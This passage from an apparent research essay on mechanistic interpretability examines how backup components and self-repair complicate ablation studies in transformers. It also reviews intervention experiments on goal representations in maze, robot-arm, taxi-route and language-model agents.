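*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a carefully chosen replacement doesn't give a component a single fixed importance. Researchers can patch a head between a normal prompt and an altered one in two ways. Noising runs the network on the normal prompt and gives the head its output from the altered one, as in resample ablation. Denoising runs the network on the altered prompt and gives the head its normal output.

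Let the first letter in $Y_{NA}$ stand for the prompt the network runs on and the second for the prompt that supplies the head's output, with $N$ for normal and $A$ for altered. Then

$$\text{noising loss} = Y_{NN}-Y_{NA}, \qquad \text{denoising gain} = Y_{AN}-Y_{AA}$$

$$\text{interaction} = \text{noising loss} - \text{denoising gain}$$

The head's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, because the residual stream carries other information around every head and later layers combine it nonlinearly with the head's output. If the head's effect just added to everything else, the two measurements would agree and the interaction would be zero.

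On the IOI task, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each altered prompt. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, had a denoising gain of 2.575 but a noising loss of only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. It ranked first of the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Self-repair would produce a negative interaction like this, because the head matters less when the rest of the network is working normally.

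Denoising can also miss important components. The heads that detect the repeated name had denoising gains close to zero, because their signal is useful only if later heads are in a state to use it. Ranking heads by denoising would have left eight of these nine heads out of a 26-head circuit, while noising included all nine. A goal circuit that works by steering later components would probably resemble these heads, so a test that only restores the circuit in an otherwise altered run could miss it.

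The effect of ablating one group of heads can depend on whether another group is intact. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. These heads help the model when the circuit is present but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone, so an experimenter who assumed that they always help would misread the joint ablation.

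A negative interaction also doesn't identify which components a head interacts with. Of the four backup name movers with a negative interaction, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so a negative interaction isn't enough to show that a head stands in for the name movers. Another backup, head 2 in layer 10, had almost no overall interaction, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

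Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how different the two prompts are:

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and the last term measures how sharply the later computation $\Psi$ curves. When the altered IOI prompt only swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically (correlation 0.92). With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

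Closely matched prompts therefore make patching easier to interpret, but they can also cause it to miss components. With the names swapped, noising would have left all four induction heads out of the top 26, even though one of them ranked second with unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise measuring the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it, since a large interaction is a sign that a component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components.

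### Contribution and removal in use

On the IOI task, ablating the name movers reduced performance by 0.28 when the rest of the network could respond, and by 0.85 when the backups were frozen. Both figures are correct. The 0.85 estimates what the name movers contribute while the backups behave normally, whereas the 0.28 is how much performance would drop if someone disabled the name movers while the model was in use, because the backups would then be free to respond.

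For a goal circuit, a frozen run is the better test of whether C carries the goal in the intact model. If ablating C stops the model from pursuing the goal only when the backups are frozen, and the model's other abilities survive, that supports the localization hypothesis. But disabling C alone wouldn't stop the model from pursuing the goal, as the run with the backups free showed.

The other controls support narrower claims. Fixing the divisors rules out normalization as the cause of a response, but a backup could still be the cause. Path patching can establish that C influences a particular later component. A direct effect measures only what C writes directly to the output. A gradient score is a reason to test a component, and a series of doses shows how the network responds as C's signal weakens. None of these controls can establish on its own that the signal is a goal.

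## How can hidden backups be found?

An experimenter must find the backups before freezing them or ablating them together with the circuit. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, earlier researchers had already identified the backup heads. Nobody has such a list for a goal circuit, and the obvious way to make one is to ablate each component in turn, which can miss backups.

### Two paths to one output

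Suppose components A and B each send a signal to a later component R, which is active if it receives at least one signal. Engineers call this arrangement an OR gate. Ablating either A or B alone changes nothing because the other still activates R, so an experimenter who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Gong and colleagues based their proof about dormant backups, mentioned earlier, on an OR gate. Let $q$ be 1 when the main path is working and 0 when it has gone, and let $b$ be the backup's activation. The strength of the signal that reaches the output is

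$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

In the intact model $q=1$, so the strength is 1 whatever $b$ is. Any score based on activations, gradients and single ablations is therefore the same for the backup as for an equally active component with no connection to the output. Once the main path is ablated, the strength is $b$, and ablating the backup as well removes the whole signal.

The backup in this proof is active all the time, but the output doesn't need it. A backup that stays silent until the main path fails is harder to find, because some methods that detect active backups will miss it.

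### Noising and denoising

Noising (corrupting part of a good run) and denoising (restoring part of a corrupted run) differ in whether they detect redundancy. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare the two on a toy network in which heads A and B feed one later unit. The unit can be an OR gate, an AND gate, which needs both signals, or an "ADDER", which sums them. The table shows the unit's output in each case.

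| Gate | Good run | A corrupted | B corrupted | Corrupted run | A restored | B restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Noising reveals both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Both methods reveal the inputs of the ADDER. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) credits a similar rule to Heimersheim and Nanda, who published it in 2024.

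Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to leave out backups. If an OR gate has inputs A and B, a method that deletes connections as it goes can find only one of them. It discards A because removing A changes nothing, then keeps B because removing B now matters. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Either circuit can reproduce the behaviour, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves more generally that a task can have several such circuits when different sets of connections contribute the same thing.

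Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising by looking for a circuit $C$ of limited size that minimizes the sum of two distances:

$$D\big(y_{\text{good}},\; y[C\text{ good, rest corrupted}]\big) + D\big(y_{\text{corrupted}},\; y[C\text{ corrupted, rest good}]\big)$$

The first distance is small if the circuit can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is corrupted, and the second is small if the rest of the model cannot produce it when the circuit is corrupted. For a circuit that includes A but omits B, the first distance is small but the second is large, because B restores the behaviour by itself.

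The researchers also use the two methods to classify connections. They assign a connection to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, to an AND gate if only noising finds it, and to an ADDER if both do. This works only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. If denoising returns many more, the researchers will mistake some ADDER connections for OR connections.

On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing circuits found by noising with the same number of connections. This would be expected if noising had missed backup paths. On the IOI task, the connections into each OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. This suggests redundancy in the early part of the circuit, and a goal circuit might have redundancy there too.

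That evidence is indirect because it depends on the classification being right. The combined circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuits did, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

Denoising also can't find a backup that was silent in the good run, because it restores the output a component had in that run, and a silent backup had none to restore. To find such a backup, an experimenter has to remove the main path and see which components respond.

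### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turn this into a search method called conditional co-ablation. It measures whether ablating a component matters more once another part of the network has gone:

1. Choose a primary set $S$, the components whose backups are to be found. For the IOI task, this is the three name movers.
2. Run the intact model and record the logits, $z_\emptyset$.
3. Ablate each candidate $u$ alone and record the change, $\delta_u = z_\emptyset - z_u$.
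4. Ablate $S$, then ablate $S$ and $u$ together, and record the change that $u$ adds, $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup u}$.
5. Rank the candidates by how much the size of the change has grown:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

The size $\mathcal{E}$ of a change $v$ is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability $p_i$ that the intact model gives each token, and averaged over prompts:

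$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't affect the measure, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The experimenter also doesn't need to know the right answer to use the measure. This would be useful for a goal circuit, because ablating it might affect many tokens slightly instead of one token a lot.

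Subtracting the intact effect matters because some heads are important whether or not the name movers are present. The subtraction also helps separate backups from erasers. In the earlier invented example with P and Q, if Q is a backup, ablating it has no effect at first but lowers the output by 0.7 once P has been ablated. If we measure effect size simply, as the squared change in the output, Q's growth is $0.7^2 - 0 = 0.49$. If Q is an eraser, ablating it raises the output by 0.7 at first and has no effect once P has been ablated, so its growth is −0.49.

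A component that switches from opposing the answer to supporting it could still be missed. If it lowers the output by 0.4 in the intact model and raises it by 0.3 after the ablation, the size of its effect has fallen, so it gets a negative score even though it now supports the answer.

The method can also be described in terms of interactions. Let $\delta_M$ be the change from ablating a whole set $M$. For a candidate $u$ and one member $s$ of the primary set, the interaction is what their joint ablation does beyond the two separate ablations:

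$$I_{\{u,s\}} = \delta_{\{u,s\}} - \delta_u - \delta_s$$

Interactions among three or more components are defined in the same way, as whatever remains after subtracting the effects of all the smaller groups. Gong and colleagues prove that

$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}}$$

The change in a candidate's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the removed set. With three name movers, the sum has seven terms for each candidate: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. The method measures the total without measuring each term. Some terms may cancel, so a candidate whose effect grows little could still have strong interactions.

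GPT-2 Small has 141 candidate heads besides the name movers. Scoring all of them takes 283 evaluations of the prompts, not counting the intact run. Measuring only pairs of one candidate and one name mover would take 567.

### Recovering the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method by checking how highly it ranked the eight documented backup name movers. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

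| Ranking by | Model state used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| GradDrop score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Growth in GradDrop score | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states accounts for most of the improvement, since the gradient method does almost as well when it uses both.

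The method's top eight heads included four of the eight documented backups, and its top twenty included six, so its score of 0.941 does not mean that it finds 94% of them. This is far better than chance, which would put about half a backup in the top eight on average, but an experimenter who froze the top eight would still miss half of the known backups. Some of the unlisted heads may also be backups, because the documented list may be incomplete.

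GradDrop's 0.665 is the best result for an importance score computed in the intact model, but other signals in the intact model do much better. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers gives 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to the correct name gives 0.96. Both rankings can find the IOI backups because these heads aren't fully dormant. The attention ranking also relies on researchers already knowing what name movers do, and they may not know the equivalent for a goal circuit.

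An experimenter can also look for candidates in the weights, since Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict from them how strongly a later unit would respond. But their prediction uses only direct connections and doesn't show whether the unit reinforces or opposes the signal, so the experimenter would still have to test the candidates.

Gong and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depended on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the IOI margin and overall change to the output. When they used these sets in place of the name movers, the average ROC-AUC was about 0.40. The backups therefore stand out because the name movers are gone, not merely because the network is damaged.

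### Completing the circuit

A circuit is complete, in the sense Wang and colleagues introduced, if it responds to further ablations as the whole model does. Gong and colleagues applied this to the removal of the name movers. Let $r(C)$ be how much the IOI margin falls when they remove the name movers while only the heads in circuit $C$ are active, and let $r(\text{model})$ be the fall when all heads are active. The incompleteness is

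$$|\,r(\text{model}) - r(C)\,|$$

For a circuit without backups, this was 0.47 logits. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads raised it slightly to 0.50. The documented circuit scored 0.30.

Choosing the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their effects in the intact model, gave the lowest incompleteness, 0.18. Only one of those heads was a documented backup, and freezing all eight lowered the margin by only 0.03. Low incompleteness therefore shows that the circuit's total loss is about the same size as the model's, but not that a researcher has found the right backups.

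### Weaker results beyond the name movers

Gong and colleagues had a documented list of backups only for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. To test the method more widely, they removed four groups of heads, using three prompt templates for each. They then froze each remaining head in turn to estimate how much repair it had done.

Growth and repair were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. It was 0.20 for the name movers, 0.19 for the induction heads, 0.07 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for the heads that detect duplicate names. The score therefore contains some information, but too little to identify individual backups. The low correlation for S-inhibition heads is particularly discouraging because goal circuits probably resemble them more than they resemble name movers.

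The researchers also tested eight other models on repeated sequences of tokens. In each model, they ablated the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads selected by conditional co-ablation. This did 6.7 times as much damage on average as using ten random heads instead. Selecting the ten heads by GradDrop in the intact model gave a ratio of 6.9, so conditioning on the missing induction heads brought no advantage.

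Those averages also depend heavily on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where both methods scored about 22. Without it, the average for conditional co-ablation falls to 3.6. In three of the eight models, taking the next ten strongest induction heads did more damage than conditional co-ablation. The test measures total damage, so selecting heads that were important before the ablation also raises the score, even though conditional co-ablation is designed to avoid those heads.

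### When joint ablation costs more than the sum

If an experimenter already suspects a group of components, a simpler test is to ablate them separately and then together. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, did this with small transformers trained to sort sequences of numbers, which had four layers with four attention heads and one MLP each. Ye selected components that looked much more important by their gradients than by single ablations. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but ablating them all together lowered it by 43.8.

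Ye calls this 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. But the ratio compares the joint loss with the average loss per component, not with the sum of those losses. Ye counts 35 such attention heads across ten trained networks, or three to four per network. If those were the components ablated together, their separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that.

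The result also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting point. In one network, separate ablations lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and the joint ablation lowered it by 14. In another, separate ablations slightly improved accuracy, but the joint ablation lowered it by 73 points.

Ye interprets the difference as redundancy, with the components compensating for one another. That may be right, but accuracy can show the same pattern without any compensation. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2.0 logits and three components each contribute 0.7 to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 1.3, so the answer is still correct. Removing all three leaves −0.1, so the answer is wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to zero even though the losses in logits just add up. Ye counted a sequence as correct only if every number was in the right place, which makes such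 threshold effects more likely.

The joint ablation of the name movers and their backups, described earlier, is better evidence of redundancy because Gong and colleagues measured how many more logits were lost when the two were ablated together than the separate losses added up to. For random groups of the same size, the two totals were approximately equal.

### Searching again after removing the circuit

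Another approach is to remove a circuit and run the original search again on what remains. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tried this in GPT-2 Small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They studied how the models complete sentences with either a person or an inanimate cause. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm.

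The researchers found a circuit in each model that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. After they removed it, the best circuit they could find among the remaining connections restored at most 0.04% of the difference in any of the four models. Even when they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best remaining circuit restored at most 5.6%.

The models did not compensate for losing those top 20 connections, but they were much less affected by losing others that also ranked highly. When Punzo and colleagues removed other sets of 20, chosen from the next most important connections, the models always retained at least 58% of the difference.

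Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that the search doesn't rule out every backup. A backup might appear only with a different measure of success or on different sentences, or be spread over many more connections than the search could identify.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers probably removed the connection from the input to the first MLP layer along with the rest of the circuit, since it was among the most important connections in all four models. If later backups depended on that layer for information about the verb, they could not have taken over. Similarly, if someone removed a goal circuit together with the components that read the instruction, the model would lose the goal even if several later components could carry it.

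A good check would be to run this search on the IOI task after removing only the name movers. If it missed the known backups, its failure to find any in the animacy task would be much weaker evidence that none exist there.

### Choosing what to remove

Conditional co-ablation finds backups only for the primary set that the experimenter supplies. On the IOI task, it still reached a ROC-AUC of 0.94 when given one name mover instead of three. Adding unrelated heads did more harm, lowering the score to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four.

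In the models where Ahmad and colleagues found two core neurons, changing both caused a larger response in later units than changing either alone. Changing only one left the other carrying part of the signal. If an experimenter identified only half of a goal circuit, the remaining half might likewise keep the backups from responding.

It is difficult to defend a failed localization hypothesis by searching for hidden backups, because the experimenter must first assume that the hypothesized circuit, C, carries the goal. If C is the wrong circuit, the search will still rank components, so a high rank alone doesn't show that a component takes over C's function.

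Conditional co-ablation can miss backups that have backups of their own. Suppose that either Q or R can take over once P is ablated. Ablating just one of them along with P then has no additional effect, because the other takes over. Neither one's effect grows when P is ablated, so the method misses both. This happens because the interaction formula includes every interaction between one candidate and the primary set, but none that involves two candidates.

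The experimenter could test candidate heads in pairs or triples, but 141 heads form 9,870 pairs and 457,310 triples. Chen and colleagues warn that searching through combinations turns circuit discovery into an NP problem, for which the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of components. Adding the backups found so far to the primary set and repeating the search takes fewer runs, but this works only if the first round finds at least one backup.

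Each round of ablation also removes more of the network. Gong and colleagues ablated GPT-2 Small's name movers together with the eight heads that GradDrop ranked highest, none of which was a documented backup. The model then chose the correct name on only 18% of the prompts, compared with 71% when they ablated the documented backups instead. The GradDrop ablation also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much. An experimenter who keeps removing components until the behaviour stops could easily mistake such general damage for the discovery of a backup.

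### Matched sets and unrelated tasks

The simplest control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components. These should also be of the same types, because ablating an MLP layer usually does far more damage than ablating an attention head. If Q is a backup for P, ablating P and Q should do more damage than ablating P and a random component of Q's type.

The experimenter should also repeat the test by removing, instead of P, other sets that do as much damage. If Q matters more after any such removal, a weakened network probably needs Q in general. If Q matters more only after P is removed, the case that Q is P's backup is stronger. The 16 matched sets of heads in the IOI experiment served this purpose.

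Even a circuit that passes the random control may not be specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models. For most tasks, removing the circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of components of the same size and composition. But with one standard search method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

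The circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, largely because they contained the same MLP layers. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead, removing one task's circuit damaged that task far more than the others. However, these circuits varied so much between examples that the neurons shared by most examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

The experimenter therefore also needs to measure how the joint ablation affects unrelated tasks. In a goal test, some of these tasks should require the same abilities for a different goal. Suppose an ablation stops a coding model from writing a palindrome checker. If the model can also no longer write a function that reverses a string, the ablation has probably damaged its ability to write string-handling code, and the removed components may not have carried the goal of checking palindromes.

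## What have interventions on goal-like circuits shown?

The best measurements of self-repair come from heads that output names and facts. Researchers have also intervened on representations of goals in networks that solve mazes, drive a simulated taxi, serve several clients or control a robot arm. They seldom designed these experiments to detect compensation.

Some of the experiments concern a goal and others only a behaviour. Reward devaluation, a classic test from animal psychology, helps to tell them apart. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes it, an experimenter lets a rat learn where to find water in a maze and then moves the water. The rat had a goal if it soon stops going to the old spot, and a habit if it keeps going there. This is because a goal representation combines with what the animal knows about the maze to produce new behaviour, while a habit produces the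 old behaviour regardless.

### Redirecting the maze network

The earliest case is the maze network that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. It is a convolutional network, which processes images, not a transformer. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels whose positive values marked the cheese's position. They claimed that these channels are part of a circuit for the goal of reaching the cheese.

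To test this, they replaced the values of the 11 channels with those from another maze and looked at the network's most likely move at the "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the move mainly through the position of the cheese, though not entirely.

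A second measurement used 30 mazes and averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square. It included a control with 11 randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, and the effect was small. It was weaker than Mini and colleagues would expect if these channels only tracked cheese. The averages are probably low partly because most squares in a maze have only one sensible way forward.

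The move stayed the same in 60% of mazes, which could have happened without compensation. The new cheese position may have called for the same move, or the network may have already been heading for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it failed to reach the cheese 29% of the time. The other 117 channels also kept their original values, and some of them may have carried the cheese's true position.

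Mini and colleagues also tried to steer the network by removing the real cheese from the maze and writing a false cheese position into the channels. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the target worked better, so they concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found.

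That conclusion is plausible, but the edits were also crude. Each one raised a single number in a channel to a value the researchers had tuned, whereas real cheese produces a pattern across all the channels. If the other mechanisms do exist, they could already be active alongside the 11 channels in the intact network, which would make them redundant rather than a form of self-repair.

### Supplying a goal to a robot

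Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot arm's movements. In some of these models, one part processes the images and the instruction, and another, the "expert", generates the movements. The researchers claimed that the first part selects the goal.

In simulated scenes that allowed several tasks, researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then took the average difference between the activations under the true instruction and under the filler, and added it to the activations at the filler's position. The table shows how often each model completed the chosen task.

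| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler and edit | 113/150 | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler and random edit | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler and another task's edit | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

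In π0.5, a single direction at an early layer was enough. The other models needed a separate edit for each position, and in X-VLA the edit had to cover the image positions as well. The edits had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part.

This is good evidence that the edited activations can select a task, but it is not evidence that the model needs them. The experimenters supplied a missing goal rather than removing one that was present, so the model had nothing to compensate for. Grant and colleagues add that they did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

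The experiments on π0.5's expert come close to a devaluation test. When the researchers overwrote two of the expert's late layers with activations from a different task, the simulated arm followed the other task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They repeated this on a physical arm, after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been when the activations were recorded. The arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials, but it went to the object itself when the activations were not overwritten.

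The late expert layers therefore seem to carry a movement to fixed coordinates, which is a behaviour rather than a goal. The early edit is more likely to have changed a goal. Moving the object during the early-edit experiment would show whether the arm adapts its movements to reach the same end.

### Removing a goal signal

Removal is closer to the ablation test that compensation threatens. One example is the subtraction described earlier, with which Mini and colleagues often made the maze network ignore the cheese. They calculated this "cheese vector" from all 128 channels, with the agent at its starting square. If $h_{\text{cheese}}$ and $h_{\text{none}}$ are the activations with and without cheese, then at that square

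$$h_{\text{cheese}} - (h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{none}}) = h_{\text{none}}$$

Until the agent moves, subtracting the cheese's contribution from these 128 channels gives the later layers the same input as a maze without cheese. Those layers can't restore the cheese's position, because all their input passes through these channels. Once the agent moves, the subtraction is only approximate, which may be why, in a few mazes, its effect differed from that of hiding the cheese. In 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square.

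This intervention leaves almost no room for compensation, but only because it covers a whole layer. It shows that information about the cheese passes through that layer, as it must, but not whether the 11 channels carry it.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, removed something much narrower from a 48-layer transformer that had learned to predict taxi routes through Manhattan. The model predicts the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. It was trained on random walks, so its own routes wander a great deal.

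The researchers found what they call a goal compass, a two-dimensional plane in the residual stream that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. They sorted positions on training routes into 16 groups by this direction. For each group $b$, with central direction $\theta_b$, they calculated the average activation $\mu_b$, after correcting for which intersection the taxi was at. The two axes of the plane are

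$$a_1 = \sum_b \mu_b \cos\theta_b, \qquad a_2 = \sum_b \mu_b \sin\theta_b$$

The angle of an activation within this plane gives the direction to the destination, with a median error of 18.1° at layer 16. To ablate the compass, Beckmann and colleagues removed the plane from the stream at layer 18. They let the model drive for up to 128 moves and counted a ride as successful if it passed through the destination.

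| Shortest route (moves) | Rides | Intact | Compass removed | Random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 31 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 7–11 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 12–17 | 115 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 18–32 | 466 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.94 |

At least 99.5% of the moves were still legal at every distance, so the model had not lost its knowledge of the streets. This and the random-plane result make general damage an unlikely explanation. It is the clearest result among these cases.

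Without the compass, the taxi still reached even the farthest destinations in 23% of rides, perhaps partly by chance. A taxi that wanders for 128 legal moves will pass through some destinations by accident, and near ones more often, which matches the pattern in the table. To estimate how often this happens, an experimenter could give the model a different destination and count how often the taxi passes through the original one.

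The model may also have kept some information about the direction. The plane is an imperfect estimate, so part of the signal may lie outside it. And because the researchers removed the plane at only one layer, later layers could have recomputed the direction from the destination, which was still in the prompt.

Another of their experiments suggests that the later layers don't correct the compass very strongly. At layer 15, the researchers replaced the true direction with a false one at every move. After up to 12 moves, the taxi's direction of travel differed from the false direction by a median of 18.1°, even though the destination in the prompt was unchanged. But the false signal was as large as the rest of the stream, so it may have hidden a correction that would be visible if the true direction were only removed.

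The compass also represents only the way to the destination. The same model has an "at-goal" feature, which detects arrival, and a "commit-to-goal" direction, which controls how directly it drives. Increasing the commit-to-goal direction shortened the average successful route from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest possible one. After the compass is ablated, the model may therefore still represent its destination and detect arrival. As with the cheese, the ablation may have removed information needed to pursue the goal and left the goal itself in place.

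A third removal experiment, in *When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (2026), concerns goals that a language model has read in text. The model makes a decision for one client while its memory also contains a competing client's goals. That memory consists of keys and values, which attention heads calculate once for each token and save. A key affects how much attention a token receives, and a value is the content the token passes on.

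Ablating the saved values for the competitor's goal in layers 12 to 20 favoured the current client by 0.283 more, in log-probability, than ablating the same amount of other text about the competitor. When the saved keys were ablated instead, the difference was 0.122. Ablating the current client's own goal had the opposite effect, so the shift wasn't a general result of disturbing the memory.

Ablating the values from the competitor's text changed 23 decisions (13.9%) to the action that suited the current client, and none in the other direction. The decisions that stayed the same are hard to interpret, because the goal may have had no influence on them or the model may have read it from layers outside that range.

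### When an intervention changes nothing

One null result comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, receives a grid as text, reasons in words, and then moves one step towards a goal square. A small neural network trained on the agent's activations labelled the goal square correctly 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, though it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too.

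To test whether the agent uses this information, the researchers made pairs of grids that differed in the position of either the goal or the agent. The two grids in a pair required different moves, and the agent chose correctly in both. The researchers then ran the agent on one grid while replacing some of its activations with those from the other.

Replacing the activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs, which covered three layers and four sets of tokens, including a set with only the squares that differed between the two grids. Replacing them at all layers at once changed the move, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. In 144 control runs, in which both grids required the same move, the agent never changed its move.

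The researchers concluded that no single layer they tested carries the information that determines the move. These results would count against a claim that layer 15 holds the goal's position, though a defender of that claim could reply that other layers had compensated.

A simpler explanation is that the original information reached the answer by other routes that were already active. Later tokens can attend to the description of the grid at every layer, so changing it at layer 15 doesn't affect the information they took from it at earlier layers. The agent's written reasoning may also preserve the original choice, since the researchers note that such models have usually chosen an action by the time they finish reasoning.

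The intervention succeeded when applied to all layers at once, but replacing every layer's activations for the whole grid is nearly the same as giving the agent the other grid to read. Like subtracting the cheese vector, it rules out compensation by replacing so much that the result no longer shows where the information is. In some of the pairs, the agent's position differed instead of the goal's, so the experiment is as much about the information needed to choose a move as about the goal.

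In one of the robot experiments, Grant and colleagues identified the 20 dimensions, out of 1,024, that best distinguished four tasks in the last layer of π0.5's expert. They replaced the values of these dimensions with those from another task. The robot still completed its original task in every episode for three of the five pairs of tasks, and in 67% of episodes for a fourth. Repair by later layers can't explain this null result, because the replacement was made in the last layer. Replacing all 1,024 dimensions reduced success to zero for four of the five pairs.

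If the 20 dimensions determined the task at that point, the robot should have switched tasks, because no later layer of the expert could have restored the original one. The other 1,004 dimensions may have carried the same information, or the 20 dimensions may vary with the task but have little influence on the movements. Grant and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the expert represents the task separately from the movements, but they don't claim that these dimensions control which goal the robot pursues.

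They also ablated single features extracted with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many rarely active parts. Depending on the model, this had no effect on 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations. The researchers consider this consistent with redundancy, but it is equally consistent with the model not using those features. Only ablating several related features together could distinguish the two explanations. Most of the concepts were motions, objects or spatial relations, so these results concern parts of behaviour rather than goals.

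An intervention can also have no effect because what it was meant to remove was never there. Mini and colleagues made a vector for the maze network's other goal, the top-right corner. They altered a maze so that a path led further into the corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to. The ordinary maze has no such path, so the subtraction may have had nothing to remove, in which case compensation isn't needed to explain the null result.

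### Keeping later layers from rewriting a signal

One experiment was designed to block a form of compensation, but it concerns a behaviour rather than a goal. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave language models requests that conflicted mildly with their learned values, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama 3.3 70B answered some requests and responded to others with a clarifying question, which Jalal-Kamali calls a derail.

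Jalal-Kamali calculated the average activation before derails minus the average activation before other responses, at layer 40. Scaled to length one, this gives a direction $\hat{v}$. Adding it strongly during generation raised the derail rate on 50 test requests from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it just as strongly reduced the rate to zero. To ablate the direction, Jalal-Kamali replaced the residual stream $h$ with

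$$h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

at all 80 layers. After an ablation at one layer, later layers could have written the same signal back into the stream.

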